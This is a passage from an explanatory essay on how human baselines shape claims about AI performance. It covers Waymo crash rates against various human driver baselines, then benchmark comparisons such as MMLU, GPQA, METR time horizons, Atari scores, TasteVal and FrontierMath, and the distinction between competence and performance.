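Without the reasonable-person test, the result reverses. The rates below all come from the same 372 reports and 50 million miles.

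| Reports counted as crashes | Number | Waymo crashes per million miles | Compared with the human 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as in the study | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Enough to match the human rate | 203 | 4.06 | Equal |
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The last row, which isn't a finding of the study, illustrates the mistake of comparing all the crashes Waymo reported, even minor scrapes, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. The same error would be easy to make with the data in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), an insurance paper that used 648 reported Waymo crashes and about 116 million miles. That is 5.6 crashes per million miles, which is also above the human figure.

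The classification is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues would have had to count 55% of the reports, instead of 17%, to erase Waymo's lead. Some reports mention the police, which provides a check on the researchers' judgement. Across all companies, the police were involved in 68% of the incidents marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". The researchers took this as a sign that they had counted too many crashes rather than too few.

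That conclusion is a little generous. So many answers were "no" that the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 incidents, or 24% of the total, compared with the 159 that the researchers counted as reportable. If the same share applied to driverless Waymo cars, their rate would be about 1.8 crashes per million miles, still 55% below the human rate. Even this may be too high, since police may get involved in a minor collision because one of the vehicles is a robotaxi.

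Correcting the human crash rate instead also removes the reversal. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes go unreported, partly because drivers want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Doubling the human rate gives about 8.1 crashes per million miles, slightly above Waymo's 7.4. People probably have more minor contacts than this figure includes, because the national estimates of unreported crashes rely partly on a telephone survey, and few people would remember or mention a scuffed bumper.

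### Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco

Instruments in human-driven cars can detect crashes that nobody reports. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, describes the institute's study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The study aimed to provide a baseline for dense, low-speed streets, which national crash data can't do. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the study's result as 64.9 crashes per million miles, based on 5.6 million miles driven between 2016 and 2018. That is 16 times the police-reported human rate in the Insurance Institute study. Most of the crashes were minor, and the rate for those with a meaningful risk of injury was 11.8 per million miles.

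Waymo's 7.4 reported contacts per million miles would be 89% lower than these drivers' rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years and Waymo's covers four cities. Still, the measured human crash rate can be about 4, 8 or 65 per million miles, depending on how minor a contact counts as a crash and how researchers learn of it.

Cruise, a driverless taxi company then owned by General Motors, helped fund the university research that it used as a human baseline for its own cars. It reported 65% fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers. Chen and Shladover (2024) criticised the baseline in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. They wrote that the university's researchers had merged two datasets and might have counted some crashes twice. The researchers had also applied a higher crash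 rate to the whole city than the one they were confident about in a small part of it. Both choices would make human drivers look worse.

Chen and Shladover used Uber's reports to a California regulator for 2020 to build a different baseline. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than Uber's drivers, but Cruise's had a higher one. Cruise's cars had a lower crash rate than the ride-hail drivers in the instrumented study, although both groups of drivers worked in San Francisco. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that instruments detect minor contacts that drivers don't report.

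The Uber baseline has faults too. Chen and Shladover counted crashes anywhere in the city, but counted miles only from trips that began and ended there. A crash at the start of a trip to another city would count but the trip's miles would not, which raises the human rate. The human data also come from the first year of the pandemic, when traffic was unusual. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were still too small to settle whether the automated systems were safer than people.

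### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's published comparisons concentrate on injuries and deployed airbags, which are harder to overlook than a scratch. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, for which Waymo gives these rates:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
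|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Human crash rates still need adjusting when the outcome is injuries. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the police-reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Comparing Waymo's baseline with the Insurance Institute's shows how much these choices matter.

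| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Insurance Institute | The same, divided by 0.68 | Waymo's human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment for unreported crashes is enough to explain the difference between the two baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is still 3.6 times as high as the other baseline of 1.87 after that adjustment. Waymo's injury rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its own baseline but only 64% below the other.

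Most of the gap probably comes from where the humans were driving. Waymo uses crashes in the areas its cars serve, while the Insurance Institute's figures extend to places such as Oakland. Dense city streets generally have more crashes per mile, so Waymo's choice is reasonable for a fleet that works mainly in the centre. Waymo also publishes the miles and crash counts for small areas, so outsiders can repeat the weighting. Still, the human baseline in a claim such as "90% fewer injury crashes than humans in San Francisco" is people driving in the busiest parts of the city.

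Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the Insurance Institute's crash data were empty. Only 19% of the crashes with an empty Waymo involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 45% of those with an occupied one. If every car had been occupied and the 45% rate had applied throughout, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen from 14 to about 19, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 81% to about 74%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

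Waymo's gains vary by crash type. Over the 271.3 million miles, it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 predicted by its human baseline. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. That fits the Insurance Institute's finding that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead but can't do as much to avoid being hit from behind.

### Comparing crashes without mileage

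Most companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang (2026) avoided this problem in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* by comparing the types of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covered 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, and Jang accepted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash.

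Two differences between driverless and human crashes held up. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes of that type, because a fleet that other drivers often hit from behind would also have a small share of single-vehicle crashes. For Waymo, however, the Insurance Institute's figures show that single-vehicle crashes were also rarer per mile.

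Jang also compared how often vehicles hit the vehicle ahead and how often they were hit from behind in serious rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, the two are equally common because each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Abrupt braking could also produce this low ratio by causing more drivers to run into them. The Insurance Institute's data show no sign of this for Waymo. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

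The harmonised data also show that tows can be a misleading measure of crash severity. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. In the full set of reports, only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle did in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared to make up a share 10.3 times as large for automated vehicles as for people. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

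The companies write these descriptions themselves, which also weakens every study that relies on them. Structured data on the point of contact showed the automated vehicle hitting the other one in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only seven of them that way. Jang thought the company's framing had influenced the model and used the structured data instead. Human readers may be less easily influenced, but the Insurance Institute's judgement that Waymo was not the main contributor to 54 of its 64 crashes is also based largely on Waymo's own accounts.

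### What the average includes

The human baseline that Teoh and colleagues used reflects how people actually drive, including when they are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

A baseline of sober, alert and attentive drivers would be lower, but it's hard to say by how much. Waymo explains that police records give some information about drunk drivers who crash, while nobody has good local figures for how many miles drunk drivers cover. Those miles matter because excluding impaired driving removes its uneventful trips as well as its crashes. If impaired driving accounts for a share *p* of all miles and is *r* times as risky as unimpaired driving, then:

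unimpaired rate = average rate ÷ (1 + *p* × (*r* − 1))

Suppose people are distracted for half of their miles and distraction doubles the risk of a crash. Two-thirds of all crashes then happen during distracted driving, but the crash rate for attentive driving is only one-third below the overall rate, because attentive driving accounts for only half of the miles. That rate is 2.71 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 overall, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 53% below the attentive rate.

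If the driver is drunk or exhausted in another 2% of miles and has five times the normal risk in those miles, the unimpaired rate falls to 2.57 and Waymo's lead falls to 50%. All these inputs are invented. Naturalistic driving studies can supply real ones, because cameras in the car record what drivers do on uneventful journeys as well as before a crash. But the assumptions would have to be extreme to cancel Waymo's overall lead. For example, if distraction affected half of all miles and nothing else mattered, it would have to make driving more than five times as dangerous.

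In San Francisco, however, the same assumptions about distraction lower the human rate from 2.40 to 1.60, almost the same as Waymo's 1.56. Adjusting for drunk and exhausted drivers as well lowers it to 1.52, which would make Waymo slightly worse than a sober, attentive driver. Given the doubts about the San Francisco baseline, this result is better evidence of how fragile the 35% figure is than of how well Waymo's cars drive.

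Older cars also raise the average. Waymo (2024) reported a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re that compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, it had 86% and 90% fewer. These percentages imply that drivers of the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Switching to newer cars therefore makes the baseline only modestly harder to beat, although it still includes any drunk or distracted drivers of those cars.

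One advantage of insurance claims is that they include crashes never reported to the police. But they mainly measure crashes for which someone holds the driver responsible, so the 88% isn't directly comparable with the Insurance Institute's 68%. Waymo's claim counts are also small. Jang's insurance paper reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Chen and Shladover objected that an earlier comparison, over 3.8 million miles, estimated the human mileage and combined results from Phoenix and San Francisco, two very different places to drive.

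The average driver is a particularly poor baseline for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that the system can drive a whole journey, but a person must watch it constantly and be ready to take over. Its crash rate therefore reflects the combined performance of the person and the system, and leaves out every mistake that the person caught in time.

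Results for supervised cars can be a bad guide to how the same technology performs without a supervisor. In Chen and Shladover's data, supervised test cars from several companies crashed about as often as Uber's drivers. Among unsupervised cars, Waymo's crashed less often than Uber's drivers and Cruise's crashed more often.

Drivers also choose when to switch on a supervised system. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that fatal crashes are 2.3 times as common per mile on surface streets as on motorways. Suppose the same ratio holds for all crashes, and the system has no effect on safety. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, while the average driver splits their miles equally between the two types of road, the system's crash rate will be 32% lower than the average driver's. A fair test would compare similar cars on the same roads with the system on and off, but even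 that would measure how much the system helps a driver rather than how well it drives on its own.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are too rare to be useful in most of these comparisons. In the Insurance Institute's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one for every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would average 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none about a third of the time, so the absence of deaths in that study is very weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

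At the same human rate, drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small. Its combined figures for serious injuries and deaths imply about three crashes, compared with 58 at its human baseline rate. If none of the three were fatal, that would be strong evidence of a lower death rate, since a fleet with the human rate would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of no fatal crashes. Three fatal crashes would be compatible with the human rate. The expected six is also uncertain, because fatal crash rates differ so much between cities and times of day.

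If an automated system's true rate of fatal crashes were half the human rate, it would need to drive roughly 1.2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement.

The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, because both tend to result from violent impacts. This inference could fail if a machine had a rare fault that killed people without first causing many lesser injuries. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together partly for this reason, since a system that caused only deaths would otherwise appear to have a perfect record on serious injuries. Waymo's published rates are all for surface streets, and it has not yet driven enough miles on motorways for the same comparison there.

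## Average people, experts, the best and the group

The average driver is a natural baseline for driving because most adults drive. Far fewer people can write code for a graphics chip or solve research-level mathematics problems, so researchers who test AI on such tasks have to decide whom to compare it with. They mostly choose one of five baselines.

| Baseline | Whose performance it represents | How researchers calculate it |
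|---|---|---|
| Population average | Everyone in a stated population, such as all adults in a country | Mean or median score of a representative sample, including people who score zero |
| Trained non-specialist | People with a good general education or some practice at the task, but no professional expertise in it | Mean or median score of a sample |
| Typical specialist | People who do this kind of work for a living | Mean or median score of a sample that includes weak and strong practitioners |
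| Best individual | One person | Highest score among a stated number of people |
| Pooled group | Several people together | One score for their combined answers, under a stated rule |

The baselines in the table usually get harder to beat from top to bottom, but a pooled group of ordinary adults can do much worse than one specialist.

### Representative adults

Burnell and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, wanted to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, which they link to having all of people's cognitive abilities. Their baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They wanted a representative sample to cover the full range of human ability. They limited it to adults with this level of education because they also wanted to know how AI would cope with real situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people usually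 develop fully only in adulthood and often through formal education.

Their proposal divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares each AI system with the human sample on all ten. They expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks.

This kind of baseline works well when anyone can attempt the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in a setup that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. The testers described this as "effectively reaching human parity" in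 a statement that OpenAI published.

The ARC-AGI-3 baseline is stricter than a population average because it is the median among players who completed the level. If only 40% of players complete a level, the median finisher did better than 80% of everyone who tried. Astra's lead over the general public is therefore probably larger than its lead over the baseline.

A representative sample is much less useful for tasks that most adults cannot do. One task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) is to speed up a financial program by writing custom code for a graphics chip, which takes an expert about eight hours. Nearly everyone in a representative sample would score zero. An AI system that made slight progress would be superhuman relative to the population average but still useless to anyone who needed the program.

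A high percentile among all adults doesn't show that an AI system matches experts. Suppose one adult in 200 has trained in a field, and every trained person outscores everyone else. The trained people make up the top 0.5%, so the 99th percentile is an untrained person's score, and an AI system could reach it while still being worse than the weakest specialist.

Burnell and colleagues meant their baseline for general faculties rather than for jobs, and they say that developers must still test a system on the work it will do. An above-average score for reasoning does not show that an AI system can replace an accountant, because it compares the system with the average adult rather than with the accountant a company would otherwise hire.

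### Crowd workers and specialists

Early tests of language models' knowledge showed how far apart non-specialists and specialists can be. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Guessing would score 25%. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was superhuman relative to the crowd workers but less than a third of the way from guessing to the expert estimate.

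No single expert could be expected to score 89.8%. The researchers based the estimate partly on the scores of top candidates in real exams, and nobody is a top candidate in all 57 subjects, which include law and medicine. The figure is closer to the score of a group in which a different specialist answers the questions on each subject.

GPQA, a science test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, compared people with similar levels of education. Those who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, answered 65% of the questions correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. GPT-4 scored 39%, placing it between the two groups. Part of the gap between the groups was deliberate, because question writers earned bonuses when specialists answered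 correctly and non-specialists did not.

Later models outscored the specialists on both tests. The results are still a good reason to be wary of the phrase "human-level" when the humans are educated people working outside their own field. A trained non-specialist is a sensible baseline for what a capable person could manage without expert help, but we learn little from it about how an AI system compares with an expert.

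### Newcomers and maintainers

Specialists can also differ greatly in how well they know a particular job. The evaluation organisation METR, where Kwa and colleagues did their work, uses human working time to measure how difficult a task is for AI. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to the results:

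chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the function's input is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. METR calls *h* the system's 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they started each task with little background knowledge of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or freelance contractor rather than someone who already knows the project.

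To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real tasks from METR's codebase and compared their times with the maintainers' times.

| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | Ready to use |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | Ready to use (on a slightly different version) |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | Usable, with small flaws |
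| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | Needed changes before use |

The contractors often had to learn about the tools and techniques in the code. The AI models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project. One job was to write simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in less than five minutes, but three AI models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. Overall, the models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would.

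If the same ratios applied to all of METR's tasks, o3's horizon of 110 contractor minutes would be only about 6 to 20 maintainer minutes. The true difference is probably smaller, because METR designed its tests to need little background, and the ratios come from only four comparisons. The choice of baseline would also affect forecasts. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and at that pace AI would need about 1.5 to 2.5 years to make up a 6- to 19-fold difference. The growth rate would stay the same if the ratio between maintainers and contractors were constant.

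Another bias in the task lengths makes AI look worse. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its time calculations. People who would have needed the longest are probably the most likely to give up, so the tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures partly because many had little to do with difficulty. Their payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a better-paying task.

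Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for the AI systems. It was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. By that measure o3 had already surpassed the contractors, but they considered the human figure artificially low.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argued that even this imperfect record of human success is a better guide to human-level ability than a fixed success rate of 50%. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI system's success rate falls to the human rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. But according to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the horizon would drop to 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives could do about twice as well on METR's longest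 tasks. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level moved much less, from early 2026 to late 2026.

METR (2026) put the same model's ordinary 50% horizon at 320 minutes. That figure doesn't depend on how often people succeed, but it does depend on how long they take, and METR has few measurements for the longest tasks. In the version of the test it released in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. METR now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

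### Atari testers and record holders

A baseline can also be low because the person has had little practice. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported that one AI system had learned to play 49 Atari video games, many of them at or above the level of a professional games tester. The tester had practised each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times, for at most five minutes each time. The researchers expressed the system's performance as a percentage:

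human-normalised score = (AI score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)

Pressing buttons at random gives the random score, which counts as 0%, and the tester's score counts as 100%. In 2019 Marin Toromanoff and colleagues argued for using the human world record instead. The table applies both baselines to the 2015 system.

| | Breakout | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | 16,257 |
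| Tester | 31.8 | 17,298 |
| AI system | 401.2 | 42,684 |
| Human record | 864 | 89,218,328 |
| AI relative to tester | 1,327% | 2,539% |
| AI relative to record | 46% | 0.03% |

In Video Pinball, the system's performance is 25 times the tester's level but a tiny fraction of the record. Both comparisons exaggerate the difference. The tester barely beat random play, so a modest gain in points looks enormous. The record holder had no five-minute limit, and in some games a skilled player can keep scoring for hours. A fair comparison with the best players would give the system and the person the same playing time.

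The tester remained the usual baseline for years. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in a common test set. This made it superhuman relative to a player with brief practice, which is a much weaker claim than beating the world's best players.

### How much the best of several people raises the bar

A world record is the best result among everyone who has tried, so it would be high even if most players were mediocre. The same effect appears in small groups. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a researcher tests two people and keeps the better score. That score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Over many such pairs, the two scores average out to the population mean and the gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the better score averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

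For larger groups, the calculation has to be done numerically. The third column of the table assumes that specialists average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10.

| People tested | Average position of the best score | Baseline in points | Chance that one more specialist beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the mean | 60.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations above | 65.6 | 33% |
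| 3 | 0.85 above | 68.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.54 above | 75.4 | 9% |
| 24 | 1.95 above | 79.5 | 4% |
| 100 | 2.51 above | 85.1 | 1% |

An AI system that scores 70 would score higher than the typical best of three specialists but lower than the typical best of ten from the same population. "Better than the best expert" therefore means little unless the researchers say how many experts they tested.

The last column doesn't depend on scores following a bell curve. If one more person from the same population takes the test, everyone tested, including the newcomer, is equally likely to have the top score, ties aside. After ten people have been tested, the newcomer has a one in eleven chance of beating the best of them.

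The best score also tends to be a lucky one. If half of the variance in scores comes from luck, the winner among ten people will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the first test but only 0.77 on a second. A baseline of 75.4 points would then be a score that the winner could not usually repeat.

### TasteVal's experts

*TasteVal* (October 2026), for example, uses the best expert attempt at each research task as its baseline. Its 24 experts were split across eight tasks, an average of three per task. If the experts' results followed a bell curve, the best of three attempts would be, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above a typical expert's result, and the best of two about 0.56. If all 24 experts had attempted every task, the figure would have been about 1.95.

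There is a good argument for comparing AI with the best human performers. In a small sample, some participants will be unlucky or poorly suited to the task, so the average would understate what people can do. A laboratory deciding whether to hand research over to AI would also want to know how the AI compares with its strong researchers.

Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. The main score is the chip time the expert baseline needed to reach a certain result, divided by the chip time the AI system needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match a result that took the best expert the full 40. Its advantage in final quality was much smaller, as it improved on a naive starting solution 1.14 times as much as the best expert did.

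The comparison favored the people, because each AI system's score was an average over six runs per task. Opus 5.5's average performance beat the experts' best, and comparing best with best would probably have widened its lead. That comparison would also have been cheap, since an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282 and an average expert run cost $9,123, about 32 times as much.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a weaker model counts as subhuman or superhuman. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, which is subhuman relative to the best expert attempts but could still be superhuman relative to a typical expert.

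The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It allows for differences between tasks and between AI runs, but it treats the human baseline as fixed. Another 24 experts might have set a different baseline, so the uncertainty about whether Opus 5.5 beats "the best expert" is greater than the interval reflects.

Much like METR's contractors, the experts were also newcomers, in their case to the system for running experiments. They described each experiment to an AI model that wrote the code, and a monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague or too technically detailed. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten, which suggests that they were still learning to use the system. Rejected experiments used no chip time, so the rejections may have had little effect on the experts' scores.

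### Teams and pools

Mathematics research often draws on several fields, and no single person knows them all. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore used teams to set a human baseline for FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult unpublished problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which about 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams. The teams had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems, which OpenAI's o4-mini also attempted.

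| | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weakest team | 13% |
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini | 22% |
| Strongest team | 26% |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% |

The model outperformed the average team by less than one problem and did worse than both the strongest team and the pool.

The pooled score counts a problem as solved if at least one team solved it. Epoch AI considered this score because none of the eight teams had experts in all four of the advanced fields, so the average team probably did worse than a team with the right mix of knowledge would have. But pooling gave people eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI concluded that a fair human score for these problems was between 20% and 30%.

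The pool also has an advantage over a real group, which would have to decide which answer is right when the eight teams disagree. The pooled score doesn't require this choice, because the researchers already know the answer. The median forecast on ForecastBench is a more realistic way to combine people, since it can be calculated before anyone knows what will happen.

Pooling helps more when people succeed at different things. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, eight teams together would have solved about 81% of them. They actually solved 35%, which means that the teams mostly solved the same problems and that most of the others were too hard for any of them.

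Pooling helps AI models too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 harder problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Together the runs solved eight, raising the score from 13% to 17%. A comparison therefore favours whichever side gets more attempts, whether it is pooled people against a single AI run or the best of many AI runs against one human team.

Epoch AI also estimated how the teams would have done on the full set of problems. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the full set, so Epoch AI gave the easier problems more weight. This raised the human baseline to about 30% for the average team and 52% for the pool. But the same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full set. Epoch AI suspected that the easier problems in the contest were unusually easy for their level. If the adjustment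 inflated the human figures by the same proportion, the corrected figures would be about 15% and 27%, and o4-mini's score would again fall between them.

Epoch AI scheduled the contest for 30 March 2025, according to its *FrontierMath competition* (2025). In June 2026, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A new AI score on the corrected set is therefore not strictly comparable with the teams' results.

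Whether o4-mini was superhuman depended on whether it was compared with an average team, the strongest team or the pool. AI systems have since improved so much that this choice hardly matters for the comparison with the teams. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of Tier 4, a set of research-level problems harder than anything in the contest, so it would very probably beat all three.

Comparing AI with the best mathematicians requires harder problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) reported that the top AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, and that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. OpenAI says that Astra has since helped to solve long-standing open problems. On a problem that no mathematician has solved, all five human baselines are zero, so they can't measure how far ahead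 a system is.

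## Giving humans and machines the same test

Even with the right people as the baseline, a comparison can mislead if people and machines work under different conditions. One side may get clearer instructions, more practice, more time, better tools or a better view of the problem. Any of these can create a gap in performance between a person and a machine of equal ability.

### Performance and competence

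Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given test. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim", so the slip is a failure of performance. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned it lacks the competence.

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected it, although psychologists who study infants and animals use it routinely. For example, babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, even though they know something about gravity. When researchers show them an object floating without support, they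 stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a real limit than chimpanzees' failure to speak.

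A test can also understate what a language model can do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways to test whether a model can distinguish the correct "every child has studied" from the incorrect "every child have studied". Researchers can ask the model which sentence is better, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. The second method often produces better results, because answering a question about grammar takes an extra skill. A model may also fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps, much as a student may need pen and paper for a sum.

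Good performance can be just as misleading as poor performance, as when a student cheats. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading human abilities into a model's output too easily, and also against dismissing an ability because the model doesn't show it in a human way. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. In grammar tests, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), this might mean expecting near-perfect scores from a model while excusing people's mistakes as lapses.

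A developer could easily abuse this distinction by blaming any failure on the test conditions. But that claim can be tested, because if a condition is hiding an ability, changing it should raise the score.

### Nested sentences

The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has one subject-verb pair ("man" and "holds") nested inside another ("keys" and "are"). Many linguists regard such nesting as a hallmark of human language.

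In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They checked whether each model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. With short inner clauses, such as "that the man holds", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. When the researchers added three words ("near the cabinet"), the models chose the wrong form more than half the time for one combination of singular and plural nouns.

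The human results came from an earlier experiment described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one Italian psychology students read sentences one word at a time and judged whether each was correct. They had 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions and were told after every sentence whether they had answered correctly. GPT-2 had no instructions, practice or feedback.

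Even with this help, the students did only marginally better than chance on the inner verb of the longer sentences (p = 0.028). They also read Italian, while GPT-2 was tested in English, and the two were scored differently. Students were marked wrong only when they missed a grammatical mistake, so a student who called every sentence incorrect would have had a perfect score. GPT-2 had to choose between two verbs, so it could not benefit from such a bias. The phrase "unlike humans" was therefore based on a small human advantage in a different test.

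In 2023 Andrew Lampinen gave language models a prompt containing a few examples, to match the training that people had received. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test. Models had previously scored below the same human baseline.

The examples may have taught the models something instead of revealing what they already knew. The same is true of the students' practice and feedback, which were far more extensive. Testing untrained people would help show how much the training contributed. Until someone does, this experiment can't support the claim that people have a grammatical ability that language models lack.

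### Doctors without books or colleagues

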